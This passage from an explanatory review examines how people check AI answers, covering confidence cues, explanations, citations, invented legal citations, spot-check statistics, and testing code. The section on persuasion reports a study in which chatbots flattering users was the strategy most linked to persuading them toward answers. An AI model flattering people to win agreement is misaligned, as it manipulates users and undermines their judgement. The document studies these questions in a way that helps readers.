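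A confident tone can therefore be useful or misleading, depending on what determines it. The researchers reanalysed their data using only the judgements in which the stated certainty happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people were clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The result is a simulation, because nobody had used a system that adjusted its tone to match its confidence, but it suggests that readers would take accurate expressions of doubt seriously.

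Yet the participants who also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves did no better when the certainty matched. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know the right one. Across these experiments, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. For someone without the relevant knowledge, recognising a doubtful answer is mainly useful as a reason to look for the answer elsewhere.

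### Reasons and explanations

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT-4o, since superseded, to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine. They rejected only one of its 34 right answers. On average, they were slightly more confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. One participant said that the more ChatGPT could explain an answer, the more they could rely on it.

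The experiment with Theta tested this on a larger scale. Each of the 308 participants answered eight questions. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half came with an explanation, and half came with links to sources, in every combination. Participants weren't told whether they were right. The table shows how often they accepted Theta's answers about strange facts, alongside the equivalent figures from Palod and colleagues' experiment with exam problems. In that experiment, each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. Some saw an argument for the answer, written afterwards, while others saw the model's reasoning trace (the long working text it produces before answering) or a summary of the trace. The d′ values are calculated from the overall rates.

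| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange facts: answer only | 67% | 78% | −0.33 |
| Strange facts: explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 |
| Strange facts: links | 73% | 68% | 0.15 |
| Strange facts: explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 0.10 |
| Exam problems: answer only | 60% | 54% | 0.16 |
| Exam problems: argument in favour | 74% | 58% | 0.44 |
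| Exam problems: reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 0.57 |
| Exam problems: summary of trace | 66% | 51% | 0.39 |

Theta's explanations made people accept more of its answers, whether right or wrong. Links raised acceptance of right answers but lowered acceptance of wrong ones, although participants clicked on them only about a quarter of the time.

Participants could tell little about whether an answer was right from reading its explanation. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well Theta had justified its answer at 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also made them less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. They would have asked one about 71% of the right answers that came without links or an explanation, but only 28% when an explanation was added. Some participants, 28 in all, wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation. A missing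 explanation is a poor reason to reject a correct answer, and it may account for some of the false alarms.

Palod and colleagues similarly conclude from the exam problems that traces and one-sided arguments increase acceptance "regardless of their correctness", but their figures don't quite support this. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by about 4. So the reasons seem to have given participants some real help, perhaps because people who remember their school physics can spot a wrong step in an argument even when they couldn't solve the problem themselves. Explanations that argued both for and against an answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers to 47%. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong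 answers, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

Whether participants found a trace helpful did not indicate its quality. They accepted 87% of answers when they said the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, but only 36% when they said it hadn't. Their verdicts were right 56% of the time when they said the trace had helped and 67% of the time when they said it hadn't.

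Both experiments showed people a single fixed answer, so they may understate how persuasive a chatbot can be. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), conversations with language models persuaded people substantially more than fixed hints did. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion, and people who scored high on a questionnaire about how much they like to think things through resisted best. These are correlations, so they don't establish that flattery caused the persuasion.

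### Does fluency itself mislead people?

Many writers on AI warn that fluent wording leads people to believe wrong answers. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of AI advice for people with type 2 diabetes, describes a "fluency illusion" in which patients can't easily tell well-worded advice from medically sound advice. The researchers inferred this from qualitative data and did not vary the wording. To test the idea properly, an experimenter would have to write smooth and clumsy versions of an answer, with the same claims, reasons, length and stated certainty, and see whether people believed the smooth version more.

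None of the experiments on AI answers described here varied ease of reading alone. Kim and colleagues' explanations added reasons, detail and about a paragraph of text to a one-sentence answer, so any of these could have caused the rise in acceptance. The experiment on length kept the AI's answer the same, but its longer explanations also contained more reasons. The colour-contrast studies did vary ease of reading alone, but they used single sentences about matters such as a city's location, and their results conflict.

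Zhang and colleagues wrote six short academic texts about silk, matcha and quantum computing, all in the same length and tone. Some were accurate, and others contained inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty". The 81 participants, none of whom claimed to be an expert on these subjects, rated how factual each text was on a scale from 0 to 10. When the texts had no label or other signal, the fabricated ones received an average rating of 6.28 and the true ones 5.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. One participant said they had judged by "how the text was worded and flowed".

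Fluency may have misled participants, but a simpler explanation fits the result equally well. People who know nothing about early Chinese dynasties can't tell a real one from an invented one, however well or badly the text reads. The study included no clumsily written version, so we don't know whether participants would have doubted one more. Also, among the texts without a signal, the true one was always about quantum computing, while the fabricated ones were about silk or matcha. If people tend to doubt texts about quantum computing, that tendency could have hidden some ability to spot the fabrications.

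If people trust wrong answers because the prose is smooth, plainer or rougher AI writing should help them catch errors. If they trust wrong answers because they lack knowledge of the subject, rougher writing would make answers unpleasant to read without helping. So far there is good evidence that polish doesn't help readers find errors in AI answers, but much weaker evidence that it makes them miss errors.

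### Contradictions within an answer

A reader who knows nothing about a subject can still notice when an answer contradicts itself. In Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study, ChatGPT gave one participant 2008 as the year Tesla introduced its first car, and later gave 2006. The participant asked three more rounds of questions about the details and arrived at the right answer.

In the experiment with Theta, three of the 12 explanations that ChatGPT had written for wrong answers happened to contain contradictions. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. Participants accepted 83% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations and 70% of those with contradictory ones. Because the contradictions occurred in only three questions,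 some of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

Even so, 70% is a high rate for explanations of fewer than 180 words that disproved their own answers. The researchers had expected most people to notice, since spotting the contradictions took no special knowledge. Those who did notice caught an error without knowing the subject or opening a source, but this works only when the AI makes a mistake in its explanation as well as its answer. The other nine wrong explanations were internally consistent.

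## Citations and source checks

A reader who doesn't know a subject can still check an answer against its sources. Checking the sources can mean noticing that a claim has a citation, confirming that the cited source exists, judging whether it is reputable, or reading it to see whether it supports the claim. People often do one of these and feel they have done all four.

### One claim, four checks

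Suppose the owner of a recipe website asks an AI system how often people open the sources in Google's AI summaries. The system answers that they do so in 8% of visits, and links to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). The answer is made up, but the page is real.

Readers can easily see which claims in an AI output link to a source and which don't. Claims without a source are common. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that 20.8% of the 24,060 statements in Google's AI summaries of medical topics were factual claims with no citation. A link doesn't show that a claim is true, though, because an AI system can also attach one to a false claim.

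The owner then clicks the link, and a page with the right title opens. This rules out a dead link or an invented reference, but the owner still hasn't checked what is on the page.

Next, the owner considers who published the page. Pew is a well-known research organisation, and the page explains how Pew collected its data. Checking a publisher's reputation can reveal that a claim rests on an advertisement or an anonymous post, but not that the AI misread a good source.

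A reader has to read the cited page to find the error. The AI said that people clicked on a link in the AI summary in 8% of visits to pages that had one, but Pew found that they did so in 1%. The 8% figure is for clicks on ordinary search results on those pages. A hasty reader who searches the page for "8%" could miss the mistake, because the search leads to a sentence about AI summaries and clicks.

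Even a careful reader can establish only that a source supports a claim. The source may still be wrong, newer data may contradict it, or the answer may have left something out.

### Citations and trust

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults text from Google's AI summaries on nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. Some participants saw the text alone, and others saw it with reference links that were either valid or else broken or invented. Links made participants trust the text more and made them more willing to share it with a friend, and broken or invented links did so as much as valid ones. The effect was stronger among people with less education and was significant for only three of the nine questions: jobs lost to AI, civilian oversight of the police, and inflation.

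The text was the same whether the links were good or bad, so people who trusted it because of a broken link didn't necessarily believe anything false. But if good and bad links raise trust equally, people can't use that trust to tell a well-sourced answer from a badly sourced one.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ten questions of their own. ChatGPT (GPT-4) wrote the answers, and participants rated their trust in each from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw zero, one or five citations. The researchers produced valid citations by searching Google for ChatGPT's answer and attaching the top results, and random ones by attaching results from other participants' questions. GPT-4 is long out of date, but this matters little here because it didn't choose the citations.

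Participants trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust as much as five. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, which seems to conflict with Li and Aral's result. However, each citation appeared only as a number in brackets, and participants saw its web address only when they moved the mouse over it. Until then, a random citation looked the same as a valid one. The difference in trust must therefore come from the participants who looked at the addresses, from their suspicion of later answers, or from chance differences between the groups.

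Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, just under 10%. Moving the mouse over a citation number was enough to count as a check. More than half of the participants who saw citations never checked one.

Participants gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues had predicted this because they expected people to monitor what they don't trust. But participants chose whether to check, so the data can't show whether doubt caused the checking or resulted from it. When participants checked random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that was not statistically significant. An irrelevant citation therefore seems to add no trust once someone has checked it, though this comparison rests on few answers. The 7.55 rating is still high, which is reasonable because an irrelevant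 citation doesn't make an answer wrong.

Neither experiment measured whether citations help people catch errors. Kim and colleagues tested this in their experiment with strange facts and found that links made people slightly less likely to accept wrong answers.

### How seldom people open the links

The figures in the recipe-site example come from the best behavioural data on this question. Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary, and 88% of the summaries cited three or more sources. People clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of those visits, compared with 16% of visits to pages without a summary.

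They also clicked on ordinary results about half as often when a summary appeared, in 8% of visits rather than 15%. Summaries may not have caused all of that difference, because Google shows them more often for questions and long searches, which may need fewer clicks anyway. The 1% figure doesn't depend on this comparison. Pew had to repeat the searches in April to see what the summaries cited, and it collected at most three links from each, so it probably missed some clicks. Even if it missed two in every three, the true rate would be only 3%.

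This is hard to reconcile with the Reuters Institute's survey, in which 33% said they always or often clicked such links. The two studies cover different people, but a gap this large suggests that many respondents overstate how often they click.

Researchers, who have more at stake, also skip these checks. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a small survey in which 39 of 94 authors said they copied reference entries into their papers without checking them, and 13 of 75 AI users said they cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of 30 peer reviewers, 23 did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one.

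### What people would find if they looked

For AI systems that search the web, confirming that a source exists now catches few errors. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave research questions to 14 models with web search and tested their citations in three ways. A program checked whether each link worked. An AI judge decided whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the specific facts. The table shows results for five of the models, all since superseded.

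| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

If a reader opened 100 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's links and checked only whether each page was on topic, they would accept about 90 of the citations. At least 31 of those 90 would not support the claim.

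The true rates of support may be somewhat higher than reported. When the judge was unsure about a claim, it counted the claim as unsupported. The researchers also treated a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it, which the model may not have intended. But strict grading can't explain all of the low scores, because they changed with the amount of searching. When Onweller and colleagues let GPT-5.4 make up to 150 tool calls instead of two, the share of claims that its sources supported fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so a long, heavily researched report may look more reliable than a quick answer but need more checking.

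A source can also support only part of a claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions and examined 4,649 citations to real papers. An AI judge found that 37% fully supported the claim, 47% partly supported it, and 16% were to the wrong paper. A second AI judge put the share of wrong papers at 11%. Partial support is harder for a reader to deal with, because the paper is relevant but the claim goes further than the evidence. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), for instance, AI systems received real papers and judged how closely each matched a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims that a paper was a near match.

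Two audits of Google's AI summaries differed widely on how often the summaries matched their cited sources. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that 89% of 98,020 claims were consistent with the cited pages, 7% appeared in none of them, and just under 3% contradicted one. Some of that 7% were weather readings that Google may have taken correctly from data feeds. *Does the Citation Matter?* found that the cited text supported only 47% of the medical statements that the researchers could score.

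Medical claims may be harder to summarise faithfully, and the audits used different automated judges. The audit with the higher figure also compared each claim with every page the summary cited and accepted vague matches, while the medical audit compared each statement with the text cited directly for it. A reader who clicks the link beside a sentence is doing something closer to the medical audit's check, and may find no support there even if another cited source supports the sentence.

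Judging a source's reputation would catch some weak sources. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how AI systems choose and cite sources, reports that 71 to 86% of cited sources were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detector classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and an AI-written page may be accurate, but a reader who treats such a page as independent confirmation may be comparing one AI's output with another's.

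People still publish documents with invented references that they haven't looked up. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that AI had invented 146,932 references from 2025 alone. Journals and preprint moderators caught only a fraction of them.

A failed search doesn't prove that a reference is invented. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers were untraceable. After a reader questioned the figure, a second audit traced much of it to errors in the auditing program. Most of the references that were actually faulty combined pieces of real ones. A search for only the author or the journal may therefore find a match for a paper that doesn't exist, so people need to check that the title, authors, journal and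 year belong together.

Reading sources is slow, but AI may speed it up. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a set of AI agents that write and check papers, and tests its AI auditor on planted citations to the wrong paper. One was attached to a sentence about robust loss functions (training rules that tolerate mislabelled data), but the cited paper proposed a way of correcting the loss. A reader who knew only the paper's title could easily accept the citation. The auditor flagged every planted miscitation in three repetitions and raised no false alarms on the genuine citations.

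### Searching for the answer instead

A user can also ignore the AI's citations and search for the answer independently. This can expose a false claim even when the AI's chosen source supports it. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Catch Me if You Search* with 560 US adults. The answers were either genuine or contained minor or major fabrications, like those in Nahar's earlier experiment. One group saw only the answers. Another saw each answer with three Google results beside it, as if the AI had searched. A third had to run a search themselves, using a ready-made query or their own, and upload a screenshot. All three groups rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

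| | Genuine answers | Minor fabrications | Major fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results supplied with the answer | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Participant's own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Supplied search results and people's own searches made them more doubtful of fabrications by about the same amount, but only their own searches made them more confident in genuine answers. The gap between their ratings of genuine answers and minor fabrications grew from 0.32 points without results to 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 with their own search, so they became better at telling the two apart rather than just more suspicious.

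In both groups, about 91% of the results contained a correct answer, so the quality of the results doesn't explain why people did better on genuine answers when searching for themselves. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people distrust an AI that appears to confirm itself. Or people may have skipped the supplied results when an answer already looked right, whereas those who had to search and take a screenshot could hardly avoid seeing the evidence.

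Even people who had just searched for the answer rated minor fabrications above the middle of the scale. These were favourable conditions, because the questions came from a public test set and people could usually find the answers with a Google search, whereas the tenant can't search the web for what clause 14 of the lease requires.

### Invented citations in court

Court filings show what happens outside experiments, because lawyers have a strong reason to look up the cases their opponents cite. Invented citations became a widely known problem in 2023, when a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most later decisions on such filings involve people representing themselves.

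Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and some in which the use of AI was unconfirmed. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. There were 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and thinks the total is not very large, all things considered.

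Some of the decline may disappear as he adds more cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 in late December 2025. Adding the 2026 figures brings this to 2,102, which is 232 short of the current total. If the counts are comparable, most of those 232 must be older cases that he found later, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

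An invented citation can go unnoticed for months, as one English case shows. In April 2026, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed at age 11. The record of the decision cited a nonexistent Court of Appeal ruling three times. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports that the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The error emerged only in October, when the service disclosed the record and the boy's lawyers looked for the ruling. The Guardian understands that the citation came from an AI answer in a web search. The High Court called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the mistake had not affected the outcome. Rose (2026) points out in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that this was not the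 service's first fictitious citation.

The database can't show how common such errors are, because it includes only those that someone caught and a court then discussed, and it doesn't count filings whose AI-generated citations were correct. It probably also underrepresents real cases that a filing describes wrongly, because finding a false description requires reading the judgment, while anyone can discover that a case doesn't exist by looking it up. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a court rule requiring filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", which takes two separate checks.

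In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute described in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted reworking the brief with AI and not checking the cases it cited. The lawyer then submitted a new version, which fixed only the more obvious error. The quotation marks were gone, but the brief still described the cases wrongly.

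## Spot checks on a sample

When checking every output would take too long, people do a spot check, which means they examine a few items and judge the whole by them. A single prompt can have an AI copy the details of 200 invoices into a table or label 1,000 customer comments as praise or complaint. Comparing one row of the table with its invoice is easy, but doing it 200 times uses up much of the time the AI saved.

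### How people check a batch

*Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* (2025) describes how ten people used a tool that applies one prompt to every document in a collection. All ten started writing prompts without reading through the documents. They then looked at some outputs, changed the prompt and ran it again. To avoid reading everything, several asked the AI for extra output that was easier to scan. One, who was studying trust between doctors and patients, had the AI mark whether each conversation showed trust. A chart showed that it had marked every conversation "true". The participant switched to a five-point scale, which gave more varied scores, and compared the low-scoring conversations with the high-scoring ones.

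In *Vibe Analysis*, Spivak, Krishna and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who make data visualisations. Eight looked for visible errors, which one called the "sniff test". Five checked a few data points, and five compared summary figures, such as the minimum and maximum, with the source data. Comparing the minimum and maximum would expose a misplaced decimal point that turned a $900 invoice into $90,000, but probably not a $900 invoice entered as $960.

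Developers often work the same way. Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five practitioners who build applications on language models. The practitioners typically made a small change to the prompt and looked at a handful of outputs to get a rough sense of the effect. In one company, three developers spent an hour or two trying about 100 queries, and finalized the prompt if the results looked good. Another team could arrange a proper human review only about once a month.

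Early research treated spot-checking as a beginner's habit. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied people without AI expertise who were designing prompts for a chatbot. The participants tested opportunistically and tried to fix errors before they understood them. None used the tool's systematic testing feature. They also drew broad conclusions from single failures, so they discarded prompts that may have been good.

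More recent studies show that professionals also test informally. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who develop products based on language models. Twelve began with "vibe checks", trying the system and judging whether the results felt right, and only three could explain with any clarity what they did. In a survey by Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), reported in *From Feelings to Metrics*, 82% of 51 respondents had tested models this way. Nearly all the respondents were technical users who volunteered through social media, so the figure is weak evidence about the general public.

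### What a clean sample shows

Suppose that 6 of the 200 invoice rows are wrong, an error rate of 3%. The user picks ten rows at random and compares them with the invoices. Each row has a 97% chance of being right, so the chance that all ten are right is about 0.97¹⁰, or 74%. In general, if a share p of the outputs is wrong, n random checks all come out clean with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

The exact chance that the spot check finds nothing wrong in this table is 73%, given that the user won't pick the same row twice.

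The user has to reason in the other direction, from a clean sample to the likely error rate. Statisticians do this by finding the highest error rate at which a clean sample would still turn up 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If ten checked rows are all correct, the 95% upper limit on the share of wrong rows is about 26%. If more than 26% of the rows were wrong, ten clean checks in a row would happen less than one time in 20. The limit doesn't mean that a quarter of the rows are likely to be wrong.

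There is a simpler version for larger samples. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly equal to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

When a spot check finds no errors, the rule of three estimates the 95% upper limit on the error rate by dividing three by the number of outputs checked. After 100 clean checks, the upper limit is about 3%. After ten, the rule gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%, so the rule is slightly too cautious for small samples.

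| Random checks | Chance that all are clean if 3% are wrong | If 10% are wrong | If 30% are wrong | 95% upper limit when all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 59% | 17% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 35% | 3% | 26% |
| 30 | 40% | 4% | under 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3% |

A small sample will usually reveal that a prompt has failed badly, but it can easily miss occasional errors. If 3% of a large batch is wrong, the user needs to check 99 items to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one error. In a table of 200 invoices with the same error rate, 78 checks are enough because they cover more than a third of the rows.

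A sample with an error in it is also hard to interpret. If one row in ten is wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 10%, but by the same 5% standard the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 39%. Someone who abandons a prompt after one failure, as Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues' participants tended to, may be rejecting one that works 99% of the time.

Spot checks also remove very few errors. A random sample of ten rows contains, on average, only 0.3 wrong rows out of the six. The benefit comes from what the user does next with the other 190 rows, such as checking them all, changing the prompt or doing the job by hand.

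These calculations assume that the user recognises every error they meet. If they notice only half, the chance of finding an error in a random row is 0.03 × 0.5, or 1.5%, and ten checks appear clean about 86% of the time. For a 95% chance of noticing an error in a large batch, the user needs 199 checks instead of 99. The rule of three becomes 3/(n × d), where d is the detection rate, so 100 apparently clean checks give an upper limit of 6%. Detection rates may also fall when errors are rare, as they did for the students looking for cancerous blood cells.

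Checking rows with quick methods can reduce the share of errors found. In the DocWrangler study, the AI listed muscle aches as a patient's symptom. A search of the transcript would have found the words, but only the doctor had said them, in a question.

### Samples that aren't random

The calculations also assume that the user picks rows at random, but many people look at the first few. Tables are usually sorted, for example by date or supplier. If the table is sorted by supplier and the six wrong invoices all come from one near the end of the alphabet, the first ten rows will contain no errors. Picking rows at random solves this problem because each row picked has a 3% chance of being wrong, even when the errors are bunched together.

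A user who can guess where errors cluster is more likely to find one by choosing which rows to check than by checking at random. Suppose the invoices come from 20 suppliers and the six wrong rows are the only ones from a supplier with an unusual layout. Twenty random checks have a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, but checking one invoice from each supplier is certain to include one. However, the share of errors in such a sample is not a direct estimate of the share in the table.

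Clustered errors can also distort a result by more than the error rate. Suppose an AI labels 97% of the 1,000 comments correctly, and the 30 it gets wrong are all sarcastic complaints that it labels as praise. If there are really 100 complaints, the user will count 70. Researchers who use AI to label text seem to have given this little attention. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviewed 93 papers on the practice and found only four that raised concerns about wrong labels affecting later statistical conclusions.

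Checking the rows that look odd is reasonable if errors tend to look odd, as a negative total does, but it can miss an invoice date that is wrong by a month. Users can also test a prompt on difficult inputs, which Lee and Kahng's system generates. In a simulation of comment moderation, Lee and Kahng used fixed rules to decide which of the AI's decisions were wrong. The AI failed on 3.1% of typical comments and 63.5% of difficult ones. At those rates, a check of five typical comments would find no failures about 85% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time for five difficult ones. Difficult inputs are therefore much better for finding weaknesses, but the failure rate on them doesn't show how often the AI will fail in ordinary use.

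### Judging a prompt by the rows that shaped it

When users find an error, they often change the prompt, run it again and check the same rows. Those rows are now a poor test, because the new prompt may work for them but not for the rest of the batch.

Mitra and Mahmud (2026) measured this in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, using prompts that GPT-5 revised automatically. Across 17 runs, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the examples they used to choose the best prompt, but by only 5.2 points on examples they had held back. In a separate test, accuracy on the held-back examples was 95.3% when GPT-5 could see them while revising the prompt, and 73.4% when it couldn't. The models answering the questions were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, both now outdated, so these gaps may be larger or smaller with current models.

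A change that fixes some outputs can also break others. On one set of 49 legal questions, a revised prompt corrected eight of GPT-4o-mini's 14 wrong answers but made nine right answers wrong. Someone who rechecked only the 14 would have seen eight improvements and thought the new prompt was better.

Small test sets can also hide real differences between prompts. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes two prompts that each got 16 of 24 examples right during development. On 120 new examples, one got ten more right than the other.

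Lee and Kahng asked 16 students with some AI training to write a prompt for moderating comments. With an ordinary editor, the students saved about four versions each and built test sets of about eight comments, but four students' final prompts made the same decisions on 20 new comments as their first prompts. With a system that suggested difficult comments and revisions, the students built larger test sets, every student's prompt changed at least one decision, and the AI's decisions matched the students' own judgements more closely. The system changed several things at once, so the larger test sets may not explain the whole improvement.

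The usual remedy is to judge the final prompt on new items. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends keeping some examples that never influence the prompt and adding new ones from time to time. For the invoices, this means drawing a new random sample after the last change to the prompt.

Even new samples can mislead a user who stops at the first clean one. Suppose 10% of the rows are wrong and none of the user's changes to the prompt makes any difference. Each new sample of ten has a 35% chance of being clean. The chance of at least one clean sample in three attempts is 72%, and the user will probably credit the latest change. The user can avoid this by deciding on the prompt first and then testing it once on a larger sample.

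### Criteria that shift

Users may also change their minds about what counts as an error. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues called this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They gave nine industry practitioners 100 outputs in which GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, had picked out the well-known people and organisations named in tweets. Participants first glanced over the table of outputs, then graded some as good or bad and chose criteria for automatic checks.

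Two participants began by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept any that were mostly proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the AI sometimes turned the hashtag #Nike into the name Nike, and had to decide whether that was acceptable. One gave an output a bad grade to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing that it was bad. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to see some outputs before they knew what their criteria were.

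The DocWrangler study found the same a year later. One participant considered writing criteria so that an AI could do the checking, but realised that they would have to read many outputs first, and do so again after each change to the prompt. Another hadn't thought about length until the AI produced long-winded summaries of political debates.

A user's idea of the correct answer can change during a spot check, even with invoices. A user who asks for the total may realise at the twelfth invoice that they need the amount before tax. They have then checked the first 11 rows against the wrong amount and have to check them again before counting errors.

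Some shifts in criteria improve the check because the user has noticed a requirement they forgot to state. Others may just lower the standard to what the AI can do. It isn't clear which happened with the proper nouns. A user can tell the two apart by asking whether they would have accepted the new criterion before seeing any outputs. In both cases, the sampling arithmetic applies only to items the user has judged by the same criteria.

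### When an informal check is enough

A few quick checks may be enough when an error would do little harm. Someone who sorts 1,000 comments to get ideas for a meeting can tolerate 50 wrong labels, and ten random checks will almost certainly reveal a prompt that gets half the labels wrong. One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees said that evaluation should be proportional to what is at stake. Another worked on software for clinical reports, where one wrong word can reverse the meaning, so finding no errors in a sample of ten would give little assurance.

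The invoices fall somewhere in between. With the costs used earlier ($4 for a check that catches 60% of errors, and $200 for each error that gets through), checking every row is worthwhile if more than 3.3% are wrong. To be 95% confident that the error rate is lower than this, the user would need to check well over half of the 200 rows and find no errors. Errors found in a sample of ten can justify a full check, but ten clean rows are too few to justify skipping it.

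Informal checks also make sense when quality is a matter of taste, which no answer key can settle. A developer of a creative writing assistant told van der Maden and colleagues about running similar prompts for different characters, asking whether each line sounded like that character when spoken aloud, and recording a mark in a spreadsheet. The researchers argue that these "vibe checks" are a necessary adaptation to the hard-to-predict behaviour of language models, and that better methods should build on them. Their interviews give good reasons for using such checks, but the researchers didn't measure how many errors the checks miss.

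People can also learn things that standard tests leave out by trying a model on their own work. In a survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 86% of respondents had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its test scores suggested. The researchers then rewrote standard coding problems to suit different kinds of user. For an imagined beginner, GPT-5.1 beat a smaller model in 3% of comparisons on the original problems and 77% on the rewritten ones. But the judges were AI models, including the two being compared, and a small comparison with human judges on the rewritten problems was inconclusive.

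Many tasks involve both taste and fact. A shop owner who asks for 200 product descriptions can read a few and decide whether they like the style. If the descriptions also give each product's dimensions, liking the style doesn't show that the dimensions are right. Even if the dimensions are correct in ten descriptions chosen at random, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is still 26%.

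## Checking code, data analysis and the work of AI agents

A user can check a program or a spreadsheet formula by running it, which isn't possible with text such as a lease summary. Unlike the other checks, this one gives a result that doesn't depend on what the user believes. If a script looks for a column called "amount" but the file's column is called "total", then however convincing the code looked, the script stops with an error that someone who can't read code can see as clearly as an expert.

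A failed run is strong evidence that something is wrong, though the problem may be in the data, the computer's settings or the test rather than in the code. A successful run is weaker evidence that the code is correct, because it shows only that the parts that ran didn't fail visibly on those inputs.

### Why a passing test can mean little

Suppose an online shop charges $5 for postage on orders under $50 and nothing on orders of $50 or more. An AI writes the program but makes postage free only for orders over $50. Tests with a $20 order and an $80 order both pass. More tests at other prices would pass too, because only an order of exactly $50 exposes the mistake.

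A pass should reassure the user more when the test catches a larger share of faulty programs, but the user can't tell that share from the pass message. Suppose 20 programs in 100 are faulty, and the other 80 always pass. If the test catches 15 of the faulty ones, 85 programs pass and five of those are faulty, so a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to about 6%. If the test catches only two, 98 programs pass and 18 of those are faulty, so a pass lowers the chance only to about 18%.

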